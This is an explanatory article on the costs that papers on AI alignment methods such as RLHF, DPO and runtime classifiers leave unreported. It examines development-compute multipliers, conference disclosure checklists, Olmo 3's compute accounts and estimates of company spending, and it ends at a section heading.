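# Costs that papers on AI alignment methods leave unreported

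## What does an alignment method cost, and which part does a paper report?

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI model behave as its developers intend. Some methods train the model further, while others leave it unchanged and check its inputs and outputs during use. Researchers publish these methods in papers, and other organisations (adopters) try them on their own models and products. An adopter that wants to know what a method costs will usually find a description of the final run, which is the training run that produced the model or score in the paper. It will find much less about the earlier runs, the data labellers, the engineers' months of work, or the extra computing that every user request will then need.

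The evidence on these unreported costs is patchy, and much of the best comes from machine learning in general or from a few research groups that publish an unusual amount about their own work.

### Training on preferences

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, mostly from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no further training makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model from Meta was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output named George W. Bush, then drifted to a governor, a senator, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. A version with further training answered in two sentences.

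That further training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. This teaches the model what an answer looks like, but not which of two passable answers is better. So developers also collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A person or, increasingly, another AI model provides the label.

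Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores answers to prompts. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is only accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on. RLHF needs several models at once, and the language model must generate text throughout training. According to Lambert, RLHF takes more compute, data and time than plain fine-tuning.

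Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that RLHF already pursues, high reward minus a penalty for drifting, and wrote down its exact solution. The best model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward of an answer through how much likelier the trained model makes it than the starting model did. The rescaling factor is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains is a loss, a number that training pushes down:

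$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, which is the frozen starting model. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The quantity g(y) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely training has made an answer. At the start the two models are identical, so g is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as g rises for the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones.

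Someone has to choose several numbers, called hyperparameters, before training begins, and training does not adjust them. The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model. Training becomes erratic if it is too large, and the model barely changes if it is too small. Another hyperparameter, β, controls how far the trained model can move from the reference model, with a higher β keeping it closer. Suppose that on some pair the difference between g(y_w) and g(y_l) has grown to 10. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair is still about 0.31, and training continues to increase the difference. With β at 0.5, the loss is below 0.01, and the pair has little further effect on training.

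Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth by default, though they set β to 0.5 for summarisation. These settings do not automatically carry over, even to closely related methods. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an unusually open account of post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, reports a β of 5 for a variant of DPO that divides g(y) by the length of the answer.

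The same team compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts. The PPO run took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with eight graphics processors each), and the DPO run took about 4 hours on one. PPO therefore used about fourteen times as many node-hours, and its average scores were slightly lower. The team adds that more tuning might well have raised PPO's score, so the comparison applies only to the level of effort they put in. DPO also doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. It uses the preference data to train the language model directly instead of training a reward model first, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

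### Checking in use

The other family of methods works while the product is running. A classifier is a second model, usually smaller than the main one, that scores the user's request or the draft answer, for instance on how likely the text is to help someone build a weapon. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the answer or passes it to a human reviewer.

A probe does a similar job to a separate classifier but is much simpler. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activity. A probe is a small formula, often just a weighted sum, that turns those numbers into a score. The main model computes the numbers anyway, so the probe adds little computation, whereas a separate classifier has to process the text again. Both need labelled examples to learn from, and someone has to set the threshold. Training either one usually takes little compute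 compared with training a large language model. Their distinctive drawback is inference overhead, the extra computation or delay that the check adds to each request.

### The full sum

Put together, the cost of a method to one organisation is

$$\text{total cost} = F + D + R + L + S + N \times c$$

F is the compute used for the final run. D is the compute used during development for tuning, failed runs, trials, and ablations, which remove one ingredient to see whether it mattered. R is the compute used for repeated runs, which train the same recipe with different random seeds to see how much the result depends on luck. L is the cost of labels, and S is the cost of staff time. N is the number of requests the product will serve, and c is the cost the method adds to each request. Engineers measure F, D and R in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour, and multiply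 by the price per GPU-hour to convert them to money.

Some training runs can belong to both D and R. Lambert and colleagues trained their SFT model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on five different seeds and kept the best result. They used those runs both to measure the spread across seeds and to choose a model. It hardly matters which entry the runs go under, as long as nobody counts them twice.

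Every cost except N × c is paid once per model. An adopter that moves to a new base model has to run DPO again, and also has to retrain its probe because the internal numbers have changed. N × c recurs for as long as the product runs, and it depends far more on the adopter than on the method. At an invented figure of a hundredth of a cent per request, this recurring cost would be $36.50 a year for an internal tool with a thousand requests a day and $3.65 million a year for a service with a hundred million requests a day.

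Developers can also shift computation between training and use. Rafailov and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling as a baseline, in which the model writes N answers to each request and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. On dialogue, DPO did about as well as the best of 128. Best-of-N skips the last stage of training, so it would look efficient in a table that listed only training costs. But the model has to write 128 answers to deliver one, and Rafailov and colleagues call the method computationally impractical even for moderate N.

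### What the inventor pays and what the adopter pays again

| Cost | For the inventor | For an adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | The run behind the published score | A run on its own model, at that model's size |
| Development compute | Finding the method, dead ends included | Fitting the settings to its own model and data |
| Repeated runs | Checking that the gain is not luck | Checking that the gain survives in the new setting |
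| Labels | Often little, where public data suit the experiment | New labels, unless public data suit the product |
| Staff time | Inventing, testing, writing up | Getting the method to work and keeping it working |
| Cost per request | Test queries only, unless the inventor also runs a product | All of it |

Even the final run's compute has to be rescaled for a model of a different size. Lambert and colleagues ran DPO on their 8-billion-parameter model for 10 hours on 8 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. Their 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, or 1,216 GPU-hours.

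The gap between the two columns is widest for labels. Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 labelled conversations from the AI company Anthropic for their dialogue experiment, and human judgements gathered by an earlier research team for summarisation. Their third task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and they used a ready-made sentiment classifier to label the data. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed six pairs from every four, producing 150,000 pairs without a human judge. The training labels therefore cost the inventors of DPO close to nothing. A company building a tax adviser is unlikely to find a suitable public set and will have to make its own.

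Using public data can also add to the cost of training. DPO assumes that the answers in the pairs came from the reference model. If they came from another model that the adopter cannot get, the DPO paper's recipe adds a round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO starts.

An adopter needs less development compute than the inventor because it doesn't have to repeat the inventor's failed experiments. How much tuning the adopter still has to do is disputed. Rafailov and colleagues report good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". If that held everywhere, D would be small for every later adopter.

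### Development fraction and development multiplier

Two ratios compare development compute (D) with final-run compute (F). The development fraction is D/(D + F). The development multiplier is total compute divided by final-run compute, or (D + F)/F, which equals 1/(1 − development fraction).

Suppose a team spends 800 GPU-hours on trials and 200 on the final run. The development fraction is 800/1,000, or 80%, and the multiplier is 5. An adopter that budgeted for the 200 GPU-hours reported in the paper would have a fifth of what the team used. The multiplier rises steeply at high fractions, to 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%, so a small error in a high fraction becomes a large error in a budget. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured a fraction of 82.2% for one family of open models.

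Both ratios cover only computing, so multiplying the cost of a final run by 5 leaves out labels and salaries. They also describe the organisation that measured them. An adopter with a narrower task could have a much lower ratio, or a higher one if its first attempts go badly.

### Unreported, left out of the headline, or never measured

A cost can be absent from a paper's main claim for quite different reasons, and they call for different responses from an adopter.

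Some papers leave out figures that their authors almost certainly have. Lambert and colleagues give the hours and processor counts for their final runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT, DPO, the reward model and the final reinforcement learning stage add up to 864 GPU-hours. They also report scores for eleven trial runs with different algorithms and settings, which is more than most teams do. They don't give the hours for those trials, though the cluster's logs would presumably show them. They used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, to label preferences, and mention its lower price per request as one reason, but they give neither the price nor the total bill. Someone adopting the method could reasonably ask them for these figures.

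In other cases, a paper reports the cost but leaves it out of the figure that readers remember. Morrison and colleagues report about 4.9 million GPU-hours for generating synthetic training data. Their 82.2% reasonably excludes these hours, because that work ran on a different kind of chip whose hours are not comparable with the rest. But an adopter that applies the multiplier to a final run will budget nothing for making data unless it also reads the tables.

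Staff time is a cost that probably nobody measured. Rafailov and colleagues close their paper with a statement crediting one author with "initial exploratory experiments for DPO" and another with writing the first implementation, setting up the evaluation, and recruiting volunteers for a study in which people compared summaries. All of this work belongs under S, and the exploratory experiments also belong under D. The statement doesn't include the number of experiments or how many weeks any of the work took, and quite possibly the authors didn't know. The only count in their account of the experiments is a sweep of 22 training runs for the film-review task, across DPO and the methods they compared it with, and they don't report the GPU-hours for it.

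## What do conferences ask authors to disclose, and do authors comply?

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the big conferences require authors to fill in a checklist that covers compute when they submit a paper. Adopters usually can't use the answers to look up much of what a team spent on development and repeated runs, though in principle they could. Some authors skip the questions, and the wording also allows authors to answer properly without giving a number.

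### What the checklists cover

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors to attach a completed checklist of sixteen questions to their paper. They answer each question with yes, no or "not applicable" and add a short justification. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) includes a completed checklist. In question 8, authors state whether the paper gives enough detail on hardware, memory and running time for someone else to reproduce each experiment. According to the guidelines for this question, they should also estimate their total compute and disclose "whether the full research project required more compute than the experiments reported", for example for preliminary or failed experiments.

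The guideline only requires authors to say whether there were preliminary runs, so an author who mentions that there were some has complied. The reader still doesn't know if those runs used a tenth of the reported compute or ten times as much.

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. This is probably wise, since a threat of rejection would mostly lead more people to tick yes, but it leaves disclosure to authors' goodwill. The rules on funding are stricter. Once a paper is accepted, its authors must list any third-party support from the previous 36 months, including computing hardware, cloud services and data labelling. They must name the funders but not the amounts, so an adopter may learn that a company donated processors without learning how many hours the team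 used.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), goes further. Its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* includes a question on the total computational budget, and the guidance specifies all experiments, "not just the final runs that led to the results". Authors who lack exact numbers can give an estimate. A second question covers hyperparameter search, and authors should report search experiments even if they stopped them early or got poor results. A "no" is not grounds for rejection here either, although the organisers do reject submissions that systematically give neither a section number nor a justification. If authors followed all of this guidance, adopters would know nearly all the compute the work used.

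The NLP conferences used to ask for counts instead. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) of NAACL, the North American NLP conference, covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the range searched for each hyperparameter, but not the number of settings tried. According to a comparison in *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021 and ACL 2021 did ask for the number of settings, but only EMNLP 2021 asked for the number of runs as well.

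The current ACL Rolling Review list has neither count as a separate item. Its question about total compute is more useful for budgeting, because GPU-hours can be converted to money, while a number of runs can't be unless one knows how long each run took. But a total in GPU-hours doesn't show how many attempts the published score was the best of, as a count would.

### Three answers from 2026

Authors' answers to question 8 vary widely. None of the three papers below is about an alignment method, but the question is the same for every paper.

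Liang and Kawaguchi built a system that uses a few rounds of feedback to work out which kind of similarity matters when a language model picks examples or ranks drafts. They answered yes to the disclosure question, reporting about 200 GPU-hours for the published experiments and roughly 300 for the whole project, including development and preliminary runs. An adopter who planned only for the published experiments would have two thirds of the compute the project took. The gap may well be small by the standards of alignment work, since this method involves no training. The 200 hours also include comparisons with rival methods, so the ratio of 1.5 doesn't show how much development adds to the compute needed for a final run.

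Robinson (2026), in *Causal Edit Serialization*, trained language models to revise text by writing out edits instead of rewriting the whole passage. Robinson also answered yes, and the appendix lists processor types, running times, GPU-hours for training and the bills for commercial models. But the preliminary experiments are "acknowledged rather than included in the recorded totals". The main comparison covers 72 training runs (eight methods at three sizes, with three seeds each). The preliminary work could be small next to that, or it could have doubled the total.

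Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, answered no. Osband, who works at Google DeepMind, explained that the experiments are small and run on a single processor in minutes to hours, but gave no hardware types or running times beyond that. The answer is candid, and few readers will need to know the compute required for a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits. The omission is slightly odd, though, because the paper is about saving compute. Its method skips most of the backward passes in reinforcement learning (the compute-heavy step that works out how to adjust the model). Osband estimated the saving by counting passes and assuming how much compute each uses, without measuring running times.

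Two of the three main audits count "yes" answers, a method that would give Robinson's answer and Liang and Kawaguchi's the same score.

### What the audits found

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, analysed the checklist that authors completed for NeurIPS 2019, which had 6,743 submissions. In 36% of submissions, the authors judged error bars not applicable to their results. Error bars show how far a result might move if someone repeated the experiment, so they are often the only visible sign of repeated runs. At least 25 of those 36 percentage points came from papers with experiments, because in 89% of submissions the authors said they had described how they ran their experiments.

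Pineau and colleagues could also check one kind of answer, whether authors had supplied code with the submission. About 40% of authors said they had, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers. The claim is easy to verify, but no reviewer confirmed it for the rest, and some may not have looked. When the organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate the paper, 34% said yes.

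In the larger NLP audit, Magnusson and colleagues analyzed anonymous checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding papers that were withdrawn or rejected without review. Across all items, 62.7% of answers were yes. Fewer than half of the answers were yes for only five of the nineteen items, including the number of hyperparameter search trials, running time, and summary statistics such as the mean and spread of results. For the number of training and evaluation runs, at least half were yes, so authors were more willing, or more able, to report how many runs they did than how many settings they tried.

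These answers are authors' own descriptions of their papers, and Magnusson and colleagues found signs that some authors filled in the form carelessly. At each conference, between 4.5% and 7.3% of submissions had a yes for every item. Conferences accepted these papers less often than average, which suggests that the papers didn't match the answers.

Reporting may have improved after the checklist was introduced. An earlier team had read 50 papers from 2018 by hand, before the checklist existed, and looked for ten of its items. Eight of the ten were more common in the later data, but those data are self-reports, which probably overstate compliance, so some of the improvement may not be real. Reporting barely changed over the year or so that the four conferences span.

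Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used the papers' text rather than self-reports. They collected 13,921 papers from the three main NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025 and had a language model extract any mention of graphics processors. They tested the extraction on 400 papers they had labelled by hand. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious mentions, was 0.93 out of 1 for naming the right processor and 0.88 for getting both the processor and the number of them right.

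Chen and colleagues found that about 30% of papers named a processor model in 2020, and 57% did in 2025. The share that also gave the number of processors rose from about 15% to 49%. The true compliance rate is probably higher, because some NLP studies use no processors of their own and have none to name. But Chen and colleagues did not collect hours, cost or energy, so their data don't distinguish a team that ran eight processors for an afternoon (about 40 GPU-hours) from one that ran them for a month (5,760). The data show how many papers gave the hardware details needed for a cost estimate, but not how many gave the other information needed. It would be surprising, though, if more papers reported hours than named their hardware.

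Manual audits tend to give less encouraging results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a survey of 400 papers from two general AI conferences, in which the typical paper documented only 20% to 30% of the variables needed to reproduce it and none documented all of them. It also cites a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at security conferences. Only 40% of these came with code or other materials, and 44% of those materials ran successfully. The committees that the security conferences had introduced to evaluate such materials made no statistically significant difference.

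### What alignment papers disclose

All of these audits cover machine learning, NLP or computer security in general, so finding out what alignment papers disclose means reading them one by one. The table compares three papers on the four costs that arise during training. They are the original DPO paper, *Tülu 3* and *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which refines DPO.

| Cost | Rafailov and colleagues (DPO) | Lambert and colleagues (*Tülu 3*) | Pan and colleagues (Pre-DPO) |
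|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | Settings, no GPU-hours | Settings, hours and number of processors | Settings, no GPU-hours or hardware |
| Development compute | One sweep of 22 runs, no hours | Scores for eleven trial runs, no hours | Full search grid, no hours |
| Repeated runs | No count | Five seeds for one stage | None reported |
| Labels | Public data and a ready-made classifier | Labels from a commercial model, no bill | Public data and a public reward model, no cost for using it |

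Three papers make a very small sample, and *Tülu 3* is included because it is unusually open. Still, the paper that reports its hours most fully leaves out those spent on trials, and the one with the best account of its search gives no hours.

When a paper publishes its search grid, readers can count the training runs. Pre-DPO trains a model once, with DPO or a related method called SimPO, and then trains the original model again with the first result as its reference model. For DPO, Pan and colleagues first tried seven values of β (the hyperparameter that keeps the model near its reference) at a fixed learning rate, then four more learning rates for each of the two best values, which makes 15 runs. For SimPO, the first stage covered twelve combinations of two hyperparameters, so the search comes to 20 runs. They tuned four versions of each of four models: DPO, SimPO, and Pre-DPO built on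 either one. If they used the full grid every time, they ran 65 runs per model, or 260 in total, to produce 16 tuned models. The main text describes a smaller search than the appendix, which would reduce the total to 196.

There were between 12 and 16 training runs for every model in the results. Each run made one pass over the data, so an adopter could time one run on its own machines and multiply by the number of runs to estimate the total time. The phrase "we tuned the hyperparameters" wouldn't have given the adopter that number.

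Pan and colleagues acknowledge that Pre-DPO needs an extra training run, so to make the comparison fair they test it against a plain DPO model that had two passes over the data. They say the two use the same amount of compute, which is true of the final runs but leaves out tuning. Pre-DPO has two stages to tune, and the best β for the second stage was usually larger than for plain DPO, so an adopter can't just reuse the first setting. Repeating their search would take about 30 runs for both stages, compared with 15 for plain DPO.

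### Why the figures stay missing

Page limits are a weak explanation for missing disclosures. NeurIPS allows nine pages for a submission's main text, but appendices and the checklist don't count towards the limit, and a total in GPU-hours takes one line. The limit does push such details to the back, where fewer people see them, and NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read supplementary material. Lack of time before the deadline seems a more plausible explanation. Magnusson and colleagues recommend that conferences let authors submit the checklist, appendices and code a week after the paper itself.

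Incentives matter more. Keita and Homan blame a culture that rewards novelty and strong results, and reviewers who have tight deadlines and no budget to rerun experiments. Pineau and colleagues point out that the field publishes positive findings much more readily than negative ones. A failed training run is a small negative finding, and a normal paper has no place to report it.

Authors also have an incentive not to report how much tuning they did. Pineau and colleagues mention several studies in which new methods turned out no better than older ones after a more thorough hyperparameter search. An author who reports 200 tuning runs for a new method and ten for the method it beats invites the objection that the older method would have done as well with more tuning.

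The evidence suggests that reviewers don't directly penalize disclosure. In the NLP data, submissions whose authors said they reported running time had an acceptance rate 4.3 percentage points above average, the largest advantage for any item. This doesn't prove that disclosure helps, since careful authors probably write better papers in general.

Some teams withhold details for commercial reasons. When NeurIPS introduced its policy on sharing code, confidential data and proprietary software were among the most frequent objections. But Chen and colleagues found that, after accounting for year, conference and topic, the type of institution behind a paper was a weak predictor of whether it named its processors. Total hours are more sensitive than processor names because a competitor could use them to estimate a budget. Secrecy may therefore still be a large part of why big companies omit totals,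 but it can't explain why university groups omit them too.

Lost or incomplete logs may also explain some missing figures. ACL Rolling Review accepts estimates, which suggests that its organisers expect some teams not to have exact figures. A researcher might try something that doesn't work, then write a paper six months later about the idea that did. By then the failed run may be one of hundreds of unlabelled jobs on a shared cluster. Nobody can tell from the papers how common this is, because an author who has no logs and an author who would rather not share them both leave the figures out.

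### Would verifiable records help?

Keita and Homan want conferences to require experiment records that authors cannot alter afterwards, to stop people from inventing results. They are not concerned with cost, but the records would contain much of the information needed for a budget.

They have built a working version called K-Veritas. The author adds a short prefix to the usual training command, and a program then monitors the run without changing it. Every second, it records processor and memory use. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the code and the output, which would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. An outside service signs the fingerprint with a key that the author never holds, without seeing the training data. The service also registers each run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the record shows how many runs there were and how many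 the author kept.

One public record of an independent reproduction of a small language model, with 15 million parameters, lists the processor, a duration of 2 hours and 23 minutes, and one run with no failures. An adopter would find both the final run and any failed runs in that document.

Keita and Homan accept that this adds work, and compare it to adding a logging library. That seems right for one researcher with one machine, but less clearly so for the most expensive training runs. The records they describe in detail each list a single processor, whereas Lambert and colleagues used 64 for DPO on their larger model, and a company may not want an outside program monitoring its cluster. Conferences would also have work to do. Somebody has to run the signing service, protect its keys and submit to audits, and Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit to do this. They propose starting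 with voluntary records and estimate that a general requirement would come three to eight years after the first adoption. In October 2026 their public registry held 43 records.

The scheme only counts runs that the author made under observation, which is a bigger weakness for an adopter than the paperwork. Keita and Homan acknowledge this, and worry that a cheat could run experiments elsewhere and submit the best one. But honest authors would leave the same gap, because so much development happens before anyone has decided to write a paper. To capture it, a team would have to put the prefix in front of every exploratory run from the first day. Companies that can't reveal their hardware could also choose a minimal record, with final scores, timestamps, software versions and random seeds, but a cost can't be calculated from timestamps without the type and number of processors. Either way, the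 record would leave out human labels and staff time.

Most of the information an adopter lacks is missing because papers omit it, and that has a simpler remedy than cryptography. NeurIPS could change "whether" to "how much" in its guideline and accept rough estimates, as ACL Rolling Review already does. Liang and Kawaguchi made such a disclosure in one sentence. Keita and Homan's most useful feature to borrow is the automatic count of every run, including failures. An ordinary logging tool can keep this count without any signatures, as long as the team turns it on before the project looks like a paper.

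## How much computing goes into experiments that never reach the paper?

A few teams have counted their unpublished runs. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the logs behind one of their group's papers, on a model that works out who did what to whom in a sentence. They found 4,789 training jobs over about six months. Together the jobs took about 240,000 GPU-hours, 2,000 times the 120 GPU-hours needed to train the model once. The model was tiny by today's standards, and this ratio is far lower for large language models. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) did a broader accounting for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and included the electricity the cluster used while idle, which logs of training jobs don't record.

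Morrison and colleagues, whose figure of 82.2% appeared earlier, give the fullest account of a recent language model. They measured the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

### The Olmo 3 accounts

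The Olmo 3 project used 8.34 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, of which the final runs took 1.49 million. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 processors at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, all 8.34 million hours would cost $16.7 million, though that total also covers the smaller models and the Instruct versions.

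Morrison and colleagues split the hours by stage. The multipliers in the last column follow from their totals.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | Development fraction | Development multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 97.5% | 40 |
| SFT | 21,293 | 299,635 | 92.9% | 14 |
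| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 35,605 | 503,049 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 79,537 | 909,581 | 91.3% | 11 |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 8,335,040 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Mid-training is a short stage after pretraining in which the model learns from a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. Its row also includes the training that lets the model handle long documents. Reinforcement learning has two rows because one group of processors generates answers while another updates the model.

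Alignment methods usually belong to the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. These stages make up 9% of the final-run hours but 21% of all the hours, so looking only at the final runs understates their share of the computing.

### Why the smallest runs have the largest multipliers

The multiplier equals 1 + D/F, so it depends on the size of the trials relative to the final run. In pretraining, a team can make its trials much smaller than the final run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its standard trial used a 1-billion-parameter model and took about a day and a half on eight GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, so a hundred of these trials would add about 10%.

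DPO experiments can be scaled down much less because the final runs are already small. The four final DPO runs for Olmo 3 took between 225 and 775 GPU-hours each. To test a learning rate or a new set of preference pairs, the team has to do something close to a complete run, so each full-size attempt uses roughly as much compute as another final run. DPO development took 33 times as many GPU-hours as all four final runs combined, enough for about 250 runs on the smaller model.

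A team can do most of its trials on a smaller model. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model, but they tuned again at full size, trying four learning rates for SFT and running another sweep for DPO.

Reinforcement learning has a lower multiplier than DPO, partly because the team had limited resources. Ettinger and colleagues write that these experiments were too long and expensive to test every choice of data and algorithm. They tried datasets one at a time for the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics. They then reused the smaller model's data mixture for the larger one because they were short of time and compute. A team with more resources might have run more trials and reported a higher multiplier for the same method.

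Most alignment methods that involve training add a fairly short run to an existing model, so their multipliers are probably closer to DPO's than to pretraining's. This is an extrapolation, because the Olmo team used the same techniques mostly to improve skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. At $2 per GPU-hour, development for DPO cost about $131,000, compared with $5.6 million for pretraining. DPO's high multiplier matters most to an adopter that plans to do only the DPO stage and has budgeted for one run.

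### Synthetic data, counted separately

Neither the table nor the 82.2% figure includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The emissions that Morrison and colleagues report imply that generating this data used about 2,030 megawatt-hours, slightly more than the 1,947 used by all the final runs combined. Measured in energy, the project's multiplier is 5.3 without the synthetic data and 6.3 with it.

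Ettinger and colleagues released their training data, so an adopter can avoid some of this computing, but part of the work depends on the model. Before reinforcement learning, the team had its 7-billion-parameter model attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time, because easy prompts teach the model little. Different prompts would be easy for a stronger or weaker model, so an adopter using one would need to run the filter again.

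### Was development half of the total in 2025?

Morrison and colleagues compare their 82.2% with about 50% in an earlier study, and describe both as shares of total compute. The earlier study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covered previous OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to its abstract, the impact of development was about 50% "of that of training", which would make development about a third of the total rather than half.

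The tables in the 2025 study agree with its abstract. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours and the training runs used 913, so development used 50% as much energy as training, or 33% of the total. In GPU-hours, the unit used for the 82.2% figure, development took 680,000 out of 1.65 million, or 41%. Development was therefore less than half of the total by either measure. In GPU-hours, its share doubled from 41% to 82% and the multiplier rose from 1.7 to 5.6, so the 2026 paper understates the increase it highlights.

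The 2025 result also depends on what Morrison, Na and colleagues counted as training. They included runs for six unreleased models that they built for internal experiments, which used 84 megawatt-hours. If those runs count as development instead, development rises from 50% to 66% of training.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the extra stages in the newer project, each of which needs its own experiments. The 2025 study already covered pretraining and some mid-training. Post-training can't be the main reason for the growth, because the development fraction is still 79% without SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the Olmo 3 totals. Most of the growth came from experiments on the base model, particularly mid-training and data mixing, where development took 2.4 million GPU-hours.

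The fraction can also be lower. Hugging Face spent 437,760 GPU-hours on pretraining and mid-training SmolLM3, including development, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. The team had about three months and already had a working recipe from an earlier, smaller model. It still had to revalidate the recipe at the new size, which is roughly what an adopter does with a published method.

### Estimates from company spending

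AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, but outsiders can make rough estimates. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. By these estimates, total R&D compute spending was about 10, 8 and 4 times the spending on final runs, respectively.

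Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents disclose R&D compute spending of $216 million and $141 million respectively, each over one year. The research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2024 from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubled the research figure and brought the total to $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the rest of that year were projections.

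The cost of the final runs is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu mostly started from estimates of the arithmetic operations each released model needed. They divided by the number of operations a processor performs in an hour, which gives GPU-hours, and multiplied by the hourly price. Processors never reach their top speed in use, so for ordinary training they assumed 15% to 35% of that speed, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. Across those ranges, the estimated cost of the same model varies by a factor of 4.7. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% of top speed in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, without explaining the difference.

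For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI instead estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The run would have cost $130 million at the low end of each range and the lowest price, and $1.2 billion at the high ends. Epoch AI's central estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in the period was about $500 million, so the 9.6% could easily be off by a factor of two.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu estimate the share at 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the research behind them. Final runs almost certainly account for a minority of the spending at all three companies, but the estimates are too uncertain to rank them.

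Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. Adopters of a published method are in a similar position. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Morrison and colleagues cite these estimates as support for their own figure of 82.2%, which falls inside the companies' range of 77% to 90%. The estimates give only some support, because they measure something different. The company totals include synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, whereas the 82.2% excludes synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues also argue that the gap between development and final runs would be even larger in arithmetic operations than in dollars, because experiments use processors less efficiently. This seems backwards. An inefficient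 experiment performs fewer operations for the same money, so counting operations would make development look smaller. Dollars are the better measure for a budget anyway, because the adopter pays for idle processors too.

### What the totals mix together

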